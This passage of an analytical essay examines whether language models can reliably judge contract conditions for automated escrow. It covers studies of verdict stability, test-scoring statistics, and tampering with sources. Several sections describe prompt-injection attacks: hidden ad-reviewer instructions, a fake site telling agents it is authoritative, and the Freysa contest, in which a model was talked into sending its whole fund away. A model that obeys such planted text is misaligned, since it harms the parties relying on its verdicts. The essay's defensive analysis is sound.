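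Purushothama and colleagues put every scenario to 15 models in nine forms and converted each answer into "covered" or "not covered". The table shows how often the answer to each form differed from the same model's majority answer for that scenario. A fully consistent model would score 0% in every row.

| Form of the question | Answers against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
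| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose a statement ("not covered" listed first) | 24% |
| Choose a statement ("covered" listed first) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Models gave the same answer to all nine forms of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did so for five of the 138 scenarios, though it gave the same answer to at least eight forms for 68 of them. Changing the question from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" moved the share of scenarios classed as covered by 44 percentage points for one version of Llama with 70 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model),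 and by 46 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

On the plain yes-or-no form of the question, six of the 15 models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios, and three of those six gave it to all 138. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. Such a model would easily pass a test that checks whether its answers stay the same across repeated runs.

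The researchers tested how well the difference between each model's probabilities for "covered" and "not covered" predicted the share of people who had answered "covered". They used R², the proportion of the variation in the human answers that a straight-line prediction accounts for. At best, GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the instruction-trained Llama 0.52. No other model exceeded 0.27. With a cutoff fitted to the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

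In one case that GPT-4 misjudged, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the loss, probably because paint is not water, but GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered". The question had drawn attention to the words "internal source", which describe the bathtub well enough.

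These models are old, and most had little training beyond predicting text, but Purushothama and colleagues chose them deliberately. Judge Newsom, who consulted ChatGPT about the trampoline, had argued that models can report ordinary usage because they train on so much ordinary writing. The experiment is good evidence against that argument, but weaker evidence about current models, which go through much more training. It also didn't test whether people's answers are stable, since they saw only one form of the question. Many of them would be confused by "do you disagree that he is not covered".

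### Newer models are steadier

Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others that collected new human answers and tested GPT-5. With its reasoning mode on, which let it work through the question before answering, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its agreement with people was still lacking. If other recent models behave the same way, a builder can expect fewer verdicts to flip than the table above suggests, but cannot assume that people would agree with a stable verdict.

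The legal scholar Jonathan Choi varied the wording much more, using 2,000 machine-written paraphrases of each of five disputed contract scenarios, and concluded that models are unreliable judges. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reanalysed Choi's figures by counting how often the verdict itself flipped. For GPT-4.1, it flipped in at most 3% of paraphrases in two scenarios, 2 to 9% in a third, and between 28 and 52% in the other two.

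The two readings of Choi's data are compatible: the model looks moderately unstable on average, but most of the instability comes from a few hard cases. A builder should therefore report how often the verdict flips for each file. An average of 5% could mean that every file flips occasionally, or that one file in ten flips half the time and the rest never do. The parties can set the unstable files aside only in the second situation.

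Arbel and Hoffman also ran a reversal test. They hid a clause in each of 145 recent commercial contracts, described a dispute that depended on it, and asked models in separate sessions whether one party should win and whether the other should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the other 15%, the result changed with the party the question named. Hiding the decisive clause made these disputes harder than most, but the escrow will also produce hard ones. A simple fix is for the program to ask the question both ways and refuse to pay unless the answers are consistent.

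More reasoning does not always help. In *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking*, Wardas (2026) reports that the performance of reasoning models declined in the legal classification of clauses from German employment contracts. Wardas recommends testing a model on the actual task instead of relying on general leaderboards.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Courts are supposed to treat like cases alike and to distinguish cases that differ in legally relevant ways. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements using Chinese criminal law. They altered case descriptions in ways that should change the applicable statute, such as making an intentional act negligent, and in ways that should not, such as adding an irrelevant expert opinion or citing an inapplicable statute.

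When the facts changed in a way that mattered, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 for changing its prediction and 0.69 for choosing the correct statutes. The first score counts any change, so a model that answered at random could do well on it. Someone testing the escrow should write down the expected verdict for each altered file and check whether the actual verdict matches it, as well as whether the verdict changed.

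GPT-5.2 did much worse on the other half of the test, keeping its original prediction in only about 6% of cases where nothing legally relevant had changed. Many of the additions were hostile, including fabricated authorities and orders to reach a particular verdict, so this figure does not measure what happens when somebody merely changes a name. Chen and colleagues also built LexGuard, a system in which two copies of the model argue for prosecution and defence and a solver checks their facts against formal versions of the statutes. LexGuard raised the score for necessary changes to 0.84, but it kept the original prediction in only 26% of the hostile cases.

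A document's formatting can also affect the verdict. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models were sensitive to superficial formatting, and that larger models were more sensitive. The parties to the escrow could retype a harbour notice without its letterhead and check whether the verdict changes.

How sympathetic a defendant seems is another irrelevant detail, and models have compared well with judges at ignoring it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed nearly the opposite pattern. According to Arbel and Hoffman, changing the defendant's identity moved the rate at which judges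 upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect.

Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism*, which compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a lawsuit over a car accident. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the researchers varied whether the governing law was a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. According to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, the judges made errors under both the rule and the standard, and followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant.

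Indifference to sympathy is an advantage for an escrow party, because a supplier's near-bankruptcy has no bearing on whether the storm shut the port. But the car-accident case had a correct legal answer even under the standard, so GPT-5's perfect score shows that it applies settled law reliably. We can't infer from that score how the model would apply "dangerous" at 44 knots, where there is no established correct answer.

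### What "correct" can mean when people disagree

Suppose the parties show the 44-knot file to 30 people who know ports. Eighteen say the gusts made the work dangerous, and 12 disagree. The parties can score the interpreter against these answers in several ways.

Tests usually take the annotators' majority answer as the correct label. This is simple, but it treats an 18–12 split like a 30–0 one. A model that sides with the 12 gets the same penalty as one that misreads a clear notice.

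Alternatively, the parties can keep the whole distribution and check whether the model reproduces the 60–40 split. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams argue that a spread of replies is better evidence of ordinary meaning than a single best answer. They ran each prompt 100 times on an early ChatGPT model, asking whether buses, bicycles, skateboards and other things are vehicles, and compared the replies with a survey of over 2,800 people. A distribution preserves the disagreement, but it does not settle a payment unless the parties have agreed what share of people is enough.

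Verdicts from 100 runs of a model vary because the software picks tokens at random, while verdicts from 100 people vary because the people have different experience of wind and cranes. The two spreads may match, but somebody has to check. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, found that people and reasoning models differ on conclusions that are likely but not certain, and the escrow's question about calm weather requires that kind of conclusion. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, also warn against replacing human raters with reasoning models where disagreement is important.

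More favourable evidence comes from *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), which used nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to repeat three published studies of how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts. The models reproduced some patterns that legal textbooks would not predict. For example, like the human subjects, they judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair. This result is consistent with GPT-5's weak agreement with people on insurance scenarios, because reproducing a pattern across many decisions is easier than matching people on each one.

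The parties can also record a set of acceptable verdicts for each file. They ask each of the 30 people which verdicts a reasonable reader could defend, rather than asking them to choose one. On the 44-knot file, many of the 30 might accept both "met" and "not met" but reject "not enough evidence", because no document is missing. The interpreter errs only if its verdict is outside the set.

The scoring method can change which model looks better, for example on a test with 80 clear files and 20 on which either verdict is defensible.

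| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear files right | 80 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Matches the majority on debatable files | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Score against majority labels | 90% | 94% |
| Score against acceptable sets | 100% | 96% |

Model B scores higher against majority labels, although it got four clear files wrong and model A got none wrong. Those four errors matter most for a program that moves $50,000. However, scoring against acceptable sets does not penalize a model for deciding debatable files by chance. The parties should still require the model to give the same verdict each time on those files, or agree in advance that a person will decide them.

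The purpose determines whose answers count. A judge who wants the ordinary meaning of a statute has reason to survey the public. The buyer and the supplier want the meaning they agreed on, so the best labels are those each writes independently for the same files before signing, and any file they label differently is a gap in the contract.

### Recovering what the parties wrote

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that nobody can validate a model's legal interpretations by experiment, because there is no accessible record of the true legal meaning to compare them with. Agreement with surveys or past judgments doesn't show that an interpretation is correct.

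Arbel and Hoffman designed their main experiment as a reply. They took real signed contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and described an event it would govern. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes. In one contract, between a rapper and a booking agency, the hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show never happened, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Readers judged whether the agency would be paid after the performer slipped and fell.

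Across three contracts, where guessing would score 25%, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time. Six models released by early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. On another 119 contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 and 2026, the models averaged 87%, and accuracy was no lower on contracts filed after a model's training had ended.

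This is strong evidence that models can draw inferences from a contract's text, and its standard of correctness does not depend on a vote. However, the models were less accurate on unusual clauses. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. When they withheld the contract and gave only its title, the models still scored 68%. Much of the models' accuracy therefore reflected what such contracts usually say. In the larger set, they recovered about 94% of clauses that followed the market or legal default and about 60% of those that departed from it.

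Wrong answers can be stable. In one test document, a hidden clause let a bottle maker charge the current market price, or materials plus storage, for unsold stock. In 84 runs, models correctly said the buyer must pay, but when asked a follow-up question about the price, none chose a price the clause allowed. In 81 of those runs, they chose the ordinary contract price, which appears prominently elsewhere in the document. Repeating the runs or comparing models would have raised little suspicion.

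The escrow has an unusual term, which is that it pays a supplier even though no ship is due until the 20th. To test whether the model follows this term, the parties can write a second version of the contract that requires a ship to be due, then run the same file under both versions. The verdict should change. If it is "not met" under both, the model is applying its idea of a normal contract instead of the parties' actual terms.

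Arbel and Hoffman defend using models in contract disputes partly by comparing them with people. They calculate that, in Choi's data, a typical individual missed the average human answer by 21 to 23 percentage points, and three leading models missed it by 20 to 24. Judges' decisions also vary with things that should not matter, as the war-crimes experiment showed. But a model's instability can be measured in advance, so that users know when to distrust it.

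The comparison is fair but incomplete. When several people decide together, their individual errors partly cancel out, whereas a biased model repeats its bias in every case. Arbel and Hoffman also defend a narrower use of models than automated escrow. They want each side in a lawsuit to present model outputs as evidence, disclose the model and the prompt, and challenge the other side's outputs. A judge would then decide and give reasons. They explicitly reject handing the decision to the model. An escrow that pays on the model's verdict alone has none of these protections.

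### What an error-free test proves

Suppose the interpreter gets all 300 files in a test right. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of 300 correct verdicts in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model judges 300 files without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%, because a model with a higher error rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. When a test produces no errors, dividing 3 by the number of files gives the approximate bound. One error in 300 files raises the bound to about 1.6%.

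For the escrow, a 1% error rate is too high. If one "met" verdict in 100 is wrong, automatic payment loses an expected $500 per payment, while a review costs $200. Assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes, automatic payment is cheaper only if fewer than 0.4% of "met" verdicts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.4%, the parties would need about 750 files on which the interpreter returned "met" and was right every time.

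The files also have to be separate cases. Thirty storms with ten wordings each make 300 runs but only 30 cases, and the bound for 30 is about 10%. Few ports will have 750 past closures to test. Invented files are still useful for finding faults, but adding more of them does not tighten the bound for real storms, because real storms may differ from any the parties invented.

Even real past closures may not represent the cases the interpreter will decide. Arbel and Hoffman point out that parties tend to settle disputes with predictable outcomes, so the cases that reach a court are harder than average. If the buyer and supplier settle obvious cases by telephone and send only the rest to the interpreter, its error rate on those cases will be higher than the rate measured on all past storms.

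### When most claims are invalid

Suppose an insurer offers the port clause to thousands of suppliers and receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are valid. The interpreter wrongly pays 2% of invalid claims and wrongly refuses 5% of valid ones.

| | Valid claims | Invalid claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Refused | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The interpreter is right on 98% of claims, but 198 of its 293 payments (68%) are wrong. There are 99 invalid claims for every valid one, so wrongly approving just 2% of the invalid claims produces more payments than the valid claims do. At the escrow's prices, these false triggers cost $9.9 million, while refusing every claim without reading it would cost $1 million. Having a person check the 293 proposed payments would cost $58,600. If that person caught every false trigger, the only other loss would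 be $50,000 from the five valid claims the interpreter refused.

If half of the claims were valid, the same error rates would give 4,750 correct payments and 100 wrong ones, so only 2% of payments would be wrong. Builders often test with equal numbers of "met" and "not met" files, which is a sensible way to measure the two error rates. But the share of wrong payments in such a test is a poor estimate of the share in use. To estimate that, the insurer has to combine the error rates with an estimate of how many real claims are valid.

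### When claimants choose their cases

Both calculations assume that the mix of incoming cases does not depend on the model's weaknesses. That is reasonable when a storm determines which claims arise, but a claimant may be able to find out which files the model misreads and exploit those errors.

Suppose an interpreter wrongly returns "met" on 1% of invalid files, and a supplier with no valid claim can run a copy of the interpreter privately. The supplier prepares 300 versions of the file, the same number of trials that reassured the parties, varying the documents, emphasis and wording. If each version has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice, similar versions will tend to fail together, which lengthens the search, but the supplier can shorten it by learning from each attempt.

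The insurer's 2% figure fails for the same reason. It is an average over ordinary invalid claims, but claimants who submit only files that their own copy of the interpreter has already judged "met" will succeed nearly every time. If 500 such claims join the original 10,000 and all succeed, wrong payments rise from 198 to 698, which is 88% of all payments. The interpreter would still pass the original test because it has not changed.

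## Resisting people who want a particular verdict

A claimant can get a wrong verdict from an interpreter by rehearsing on a private copy, planting text in the evidence, tampering with its source, or threatening the person who writes the evidence. Before choosing defences, the parties should list who would benefit from a wrong verdict and what each of those people could change.

The supplier gains $50,000 from a false trigger. The parties count a missed trigger as a loss of only $10,000, but a buyer who causes one keeps the full $50,000, at least until the supplier recovers it some other way. The buyer therefore has as much reason to cheat as the supplier. If outsiders can bet on the verdict, as they can on a prediction market, they may have a motive to cheat too.

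| What someone can change | How it might happen in the escrow |
|---|---|
| The wording | One side's lawyer maintains the prompt and adds only sentences that help that side |
| Submitted evidence | The supplier sends a forged log, or a letter containing instructions for the model |
| Public sources | A port employee edits the online log and changes it back an hour later |
| The facts themselves | A terminal manager keeps the berths shut for an extra hour so that the closure reaches 12 |
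| The model's training data | Somebody publishes hundreds of pages that call 40-knot gusts dangerous, hoping a future model will absorb them |

Someone who wants a particular verdict can change the facts themselves, which leaves no forged document to find. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) mentions George Santos, a former US congressman who bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. In the escrow, a storm that shut the berths for 11 hours would not trigger payment, but a manager could meet the "closed" test by delaying reopening for an hour. The closure would still fit the parties' definition of "because of", since in calm weather the berths would have been open nearly all day. The parties can fix this by adding another decided case, in which hours count only while the weather makes work dangerous.

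Poisoning the training data is the least likely route. Andrew Hall's article for a16z crypto calls it possible in theory, but an attacker would have to act long before the contract and spend a lot on an uncertain result, which makes little sense for one $50,000 payment. An attacker could gain more by targeting an insurer that puts the same clause in thousands of policies.

### Instructions planted in the evidence

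An interpreter receives its instructions and the harbour notice as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably separates the builder's words from the port's, so the model has to infer which sentences are instructions and which are material to judge. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the material so that the model treats it as an instruction.

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a web page whose code contained 24 attempts to influence an automated advertisement reviewer. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Some of the attempts were claims that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement and that the reviewer should simply approve it.

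Human visitors couldn't see this text because the page's makers had made it transparent, shrunk it to nothing or moved it off the edge of the screen. They encoded some copies, translated others into several languages, and used a script to add more after the page had loaded, when a quick security scan would already have finished. One version imitated the structured data that programs exchange and included a field that marked validation as successful.

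Unit 42 knows of no case in which such text got past an advertisement reviewer in actual use, and its parent company sells protection against these attacks. Unit 42's page is therefore good evidence that people try this, but not that it works. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* similarly reports that Google saw malicious instructions on web pages rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

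Removing hidden text would stop only some of these attempts. In all the pages Unit 42 collected, the most common method, at 37.8%, was to put the instruction in plain view, often in a footer that few people read. In 85.2% of cases, the text relied on false authority, urgency or a similar pretext instead of technical tricks. A supplier could put such an instruction in the last paragraph of a letter about the storm, where a busy reviewer might take it for boilerplate.

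### How a contestant talked a model out of $47,000

An attack did succeed in the Freysa contest of November 2024. The organisers gave a language model control of a prize fund and let anyone pay to send it a message. The model could call a function that transferred the whole fund to the sender. Willison (2024) reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them won.

According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*, the first message cost $10 and each one after that cost 0.78% more. Most of the fees went into the fund, which reached $47,316.05. Many players tried to persuade the model that it ought to pay. One argued, unsuccessfully, that approving the transfer would serve a higher goal of mutual trust and understanding.

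The winner instead redefined the model's transfer function. According to The Decoder, the winning message claimed administrator access and stopped the model from showing security warnings. It then said that the function handled incoming payments and announced a nonexistent $100 deposit. Under this definition, calling the function looked like accepting money, so the model called it and sent away everything it held.

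A security test made up of the first 481 messages would have found no failures. Counting the winning message, the model failed about 0.2% of the time. The players could see what had failed before and were paying to find an exception, so that rate is less reassuring than it would be for a random sample of what people write.

The escrow's interpreter has no payment function. It returns a verdict, and ordinary code moves the money, so a planted instruction can't make it send the $50,000 to a stranger. But a planted instruction could still change the verdict, and a dishonest supplier gets paid if the interpreter returns "met".

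A party could get the verdict it wants by redefining a term. Suppose the supplier argues in a letter that, in the shipping trade, a port counts as "closed" on any day when it restricts traffic. By that definition, the port that turned away 70% of its ships was closed, although one suitable berth kept working. The letter might be sincere, and it gives the model no orders, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through. The interpreter's instructions should limit it to the contract's definitions, and the parties should test this by adding such a letter to a file whose verdict they already know.

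### Persuasion that breaks no rule

A party can also mislead the interpreter using only genuine documents. The supplier could send four articles about the storm's severity and leave out the notice that the berths reopened at 15:00. The buyer could hire an engineer to argue at length that modern cranes work safely in 48-knot gusts. Lawyers routinely do this kind of thing, and courts handle it by letting the other side respond.

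Models can give way to confident argument even when nobody is attacking them. Kota had three models judge the same evidence, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the models scored alone, because models that had been right switched to the answers of models that were confident and wrong. An expert letter in the escrow file could have the same effect, especially if only one side can afford an expert.

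Hostile text does more damage. Chen and colleagues' LexGuard system uses opposing models and a solver, but it still changed most of its predictions in their hostile cases.

Even a much better score on a fixed collection of attacks would not show that a defence is reliable, because someone who knows how it works can revise the attack after each failure. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack. Freysa's players did roughly this with their own money. The escrow parties can imitate it by giving a tester the full prompt and offering, say, $1,000 for every invalid file that the interpreter judges "met". A few such rewards cost far less than one false trigger. If the tester finds nothing, the parties know only that one person failed in the time available, and a better-paid attacker may still succeed.

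### Precise rules that depend on one source

Tampering with a source works on any system that relies on it, whether or not the judge is a language model. The journalist Matthew Gault explained on Connecticut Public (2025) that Polymarket uses an online map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, to settle bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 people were betting on whether Russia would capture the city of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map changed to show a Russian advance that had not happened, that the bet paid out, and that the advance then disappeared from the map.

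The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that somebody made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November, but does not identify the person or give a motive. Responsible Statecraft attributes the edit to a member of the institute's staff.

Struct reproduces the rule of a similar bet with a deadline of 21 November. A certain intersection counted as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map by then, and any later loss of control did not matter. A short program could apply that rule without error, so the wording was not the problem. But under such a rule, red shading that lasts only a few hours permanently decides the bet.

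ISW now displays one note while its staff are editing and another when the day's map is final. A rule could accept only the final map, but an intruder who edits it after the staff have gone home might still change the verdict. Requiring the same shading on the final maps of two consecutive days would be safer.

A similar weakness probably cost Polymarket's weather traders money in Paris. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly reached 22°C on the evening of 6 April, after an afternoon averaging 18°C, and reached 22°C again on 15 April. Both times, somebody had bet on that unlikely reading. The second trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd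 Polymarket bet* (2026).

Euronews (2026) reports that a single sensor settled these bets, and that its reading rose by four degrees in 12 minutes on 6 April. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint. Forum users suspected a hairdryer or a lighter, but investigators had not confirmed a cause. When a threshold is exact, a tamperer knows how far to move the reading. In the escrow, someone who pushed a gauge reading from 48 knots to 50 would turn a question of judgment into an automatic "severe".

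Comparison with other instruments exposed the spikes. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, reported both to Météo-France, and the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the second. Polymarket then switched from the suspect sensor to one at another Paris airport, Le Bourget, but each bet still depended on a single instrument. Requiring two stations to agree within a degree would have made the same trick much harder.

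### Pressure on a reporter

A single source can also be a person. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. He did not know that Polymarket traders were betting on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The rule excluded missiles that Israel had intercepted, so people who had bet "No" needed the explosion to have come from fragments of an intercepted missile.

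*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how people then pressed Fabian to change his report. Some sent polite emails asking him to correct it. Somebody circulated a forged screenshot in which he appeared to confirm an interception. Another journalist was offered a share of the winnings by an acquaintance for persuading Fabian. Then a man calling himself Haim, who spoke of losing $900,000, described where Fabian and his family lived and gave him 90 minutes to change the story. Fabian went to the police and left the report as it was.

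The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) confirms the threats and reports that about $200,000 depended on the answer at the end of 10 March. Once the outcome was in dispute, traders bet another $7 million on it. By the end of the week, they had far more to gain from corrupting a source than on the day of the strike. Fabian's post appeared to favour "Yes", but the market was still awaiting a final vote when Protos published *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report*.

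Fabian admitted to the Post that he had considered giving in, because the detail "doesn't really matter". This is a general risk of using news reports as evidence, because a reporter has little reason to defend a minor fact under threat and usually no reason to check it further. The port's duty officer is in the same position when recording that the berths reopened at 18:10 rather than 17:50.

The market's default also gave people who bet on "No" a reason to remove evidence because, according to the Post, "No" would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours. The escrow similarly returns the money to the buyer if the evidence is still inadequate on 19 March. A buyer can therefore get the money back without proving anything, by removing the decisive record or casting enough doubt on it. The parties can weaken that incentive by applying the default only when evidence is missing, and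 having a person review conflicting evidence for $200.

### Keeping evidence from acting as instructions

The simplest defence is to mark the evidence as untrusted. The builder puts it between labels and instructs the model to treat everything inside as material to judge. Security researchers call one version of this spotlighting. Developers also train models to prioritise the builder's instructions over any in a document. Unit 42 says these methods reduce known attacks to some extent and recommends also building defences into the system's design. However, the labels are only text, and the model still processes the attacker's words when it produces its verdict.

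A stronger design keeps those words away from the model that judges. One model call reads a single document and fills in a short form. A later step receives only the forms.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Berths shut from, and until | A date and time, or "not stated" |
| Reason | Weather, repairs, strike, other, not stated |
| Kind of statement | Plan or forecast, record of what happened |

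Suppose the berths were shut for nine hours on 4 March, from 06:00 to 15:00, as the port's log records. The supplier submits a letter with a planted instruction to disregard the log and return "met". If one model reads both documents together, it may follow the instruction. If each document is read separately to fill in its own form, the instruction can affect only the letter's form. At worst, that form will falsely show that the berths were shut until 20:00. The log's form will still show 15:00, so ordinary code can detect the conflict and send the file to a person.

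Code should also reject any form with an extra or repeated field, since the fake advertisement contained text imitating a finished result. The code can require the extracting model to quote the sentence that supports each entry, then check that the sentence appears in the visible document, so that a human reviewer can see any false sentence used to support a false entry.

Even with these safeguards, the extracting model can still be manipulated, because it reads the planted text. The form also loses information. If the port reopened only for tankers, no permitted value fits, and the model should enter "other" so that a person reviews the case. A free comment box would preserve such details, but it would also let the attacker's sentences reach the judge.

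The question about calm weather is the hardest to reduce to a form because, when a storm and a strike overlap, somebody has to read the full accounts. The parties could let the judging model read complete documents only from sources that neither side can edit, and have a person read the rest.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a reader check that a document came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. The port could sign each log before publishing it. For ordinary web pages, a tool such as TLSNotary can certify that a program retrieved certain data from a particular website. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, recommends this kind of certified retrieval and a fixed list of permitted sources.

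Signatures would have stopped some of the tampering described above but not most of it.

| Incident | A signature from the source | A second, independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Edited Ukraine map | No help, because the edit appeared on ISW's own site | Would probably have shown no advance |
| Paris temperature spikes | No help, because the airport sensor really produced the reading | Nearby stations showed no spike on 15 April |
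| Forged email from Fabian | Would have exposed the forgery | His published report already contradicted it |

In the escrow, the port's signature on its log can reveal changes a supplier makes after downloading it, but not false hours a clerk enters before the port signs. The parties need both signatures and a second source, because each addresses a fault that the other can miss.

If payment requires two sources to agree, the supplier has to corrupt both to get a false claim paid, but the buyer can block a valid claim by corrupting one. Using three sources and a majority rule protects both sides, because either would have to corrupt two. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting any given source, and the attempts are independent, the chance of corrupting at least two of the three is about 0.7%. If all three sources copy their hours from the port's log, the chance is still 5%, because one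 false entry changes them all.

### Why ten sources can count as one

The forum proposal gives a mathematical version of the argument for more sources. It was written to have a language model set the reference price for certain bets, because traders can manipulate the market prices that are usually used. According to the proposal, an attacker spent about $7 million in September 2024 trying to move one such price on Polymarket for a payout of $1.5 million, and failed.

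Suppose each source j gives a probability pⱼ that the condition is met, and the system takes a weighted average in which the weights add up to 1:

P = Σ wⱼpⱼ

If an attacker changes source i's probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′, only that source's term changes, so the weighted average P changes by wᵢ × |pᵢ − pᵢ′|. Probabilities differ by at most 1, so the change is at most wᵢ. With ten equally weighted sources, altering one moves the average by at most 0.1.

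An attacker who controls a tenth of an average can still change the verdict if the average is close to the threshold. Suppose an escrow releases money when the average probability from ten sources is above 50%. If all ten give 45%, changing one of them to 100% raises the average to 50.5% and releases the money. If all ten give 20%, the attacker has to change four. Limiting each source to a tenth of the average is therefore most useful with a second rule that sends every average near the threshold to a person.

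A model that reads ten documents together does not calculate this average. It might treat one document, headed "corrected final log", as replacing the other nine. This is often correct, because a corrected log should outweigh nine early news reports, but the attacker can write that heading. The weight of a source then depends on its contents, and a single document can move the probability from 0 to 1.

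Attackers already try to get AI agents to give their websites this kind of weight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text instructing AI agents to treat the fake site as the "authoritative" one and rank it first. A fake port website could include similar text.

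The proposal acknowledges that a model may combine sources in some way other than averaging, and that sources may depend on one another. A builder can ensure averaging by having the model judge each source in a separate call and computing the average in code. But the model then can't consider how the documents fit together. If one notice gives the planned hours and another announces the cancellation, a model that reads only the first will get the answer wrong.

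Separate calls do not protect against copied sources. Boise State Public Radio reports that in August 2026 a 21-year-old man published invented election polls under the name of a fictitious polling company. Several news organisations repeated the figures, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared the poll of her own race. An interpreter that searched for evidence could have found many respectable pages, all derived from one invention. The man said that he had placed no bets, and Kalshi found none from him on those races. If nine of ten equally weighted sources repeat one false notice, it can move their average by nine-tenths. Builders should count the original observations behind the pages, such as a log, a sensor or an eyewitness, rather than the pages themselves.

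In the proposal's second result, the model can combine evidence by Bayes' rule instead of averaging it. The attacker's expected influence then shrinks as independent signals accumulate, but only if the attacker cannot see the other signals while tampering with one. The escrow does not meet this condition because both parties see the whole file so that they can answer each other's evidence. A dishonest supplier can therefore shape a forged letter to fit everything else in the file.

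One reader of the proposal objected that restricting the system to reliable sources reduces it to "trust these sources", which doesn't require a language model. The objection is correct about the number of hours the berths were shut, because code can compare three logs. It is less convincing about the cause of a closure, because a trustworthy harbour master may still explain it in two paragraphs that somebody has to interpret. A language model could interpret them, but it wouldn't make them more trustworthy.

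### Publishing the model and the prompt

Hall wants prediction markets to publish the exact model, prompt and permitted sources before trading opens, so that traders can inspect the system and stay away if they dislike it. Hall thinks predictability matters more than perfection, because traders can allow for weaknesses they know about. The model also has no money in the market and cannot take a bribe. a16z crypto belongs to an investment firm with holdings in this industry, but the argument for openness is good, since a supplier, for example, cannot sensibly agree to a prompt that only the buyer has read.

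A predictable judge is also easier to rehearse against in private, and charging for real submissions does not prevent this. Under Freysa's fee schedule, players paid about $12,000 for the first 300 messages. At Kota's figure of half a cent per question, 300 private rehearsals would cost $1.50. As Willison points out, Freysa's prompt and source code were public, so players could study the system before paying for a message.

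Keeping the prompt secret would make rehearsal less accurate, but it is hard to do. Whoever wrote the prompt knows it, others can infer a little about it from every verdict, and Unit 42 lists getting models to disclose their prompts among the aims of planted text. Secrecy also gives an unfair advantage to whichever side learns the prompt first, and in a contract between two parties it usually hurts the honest one more.

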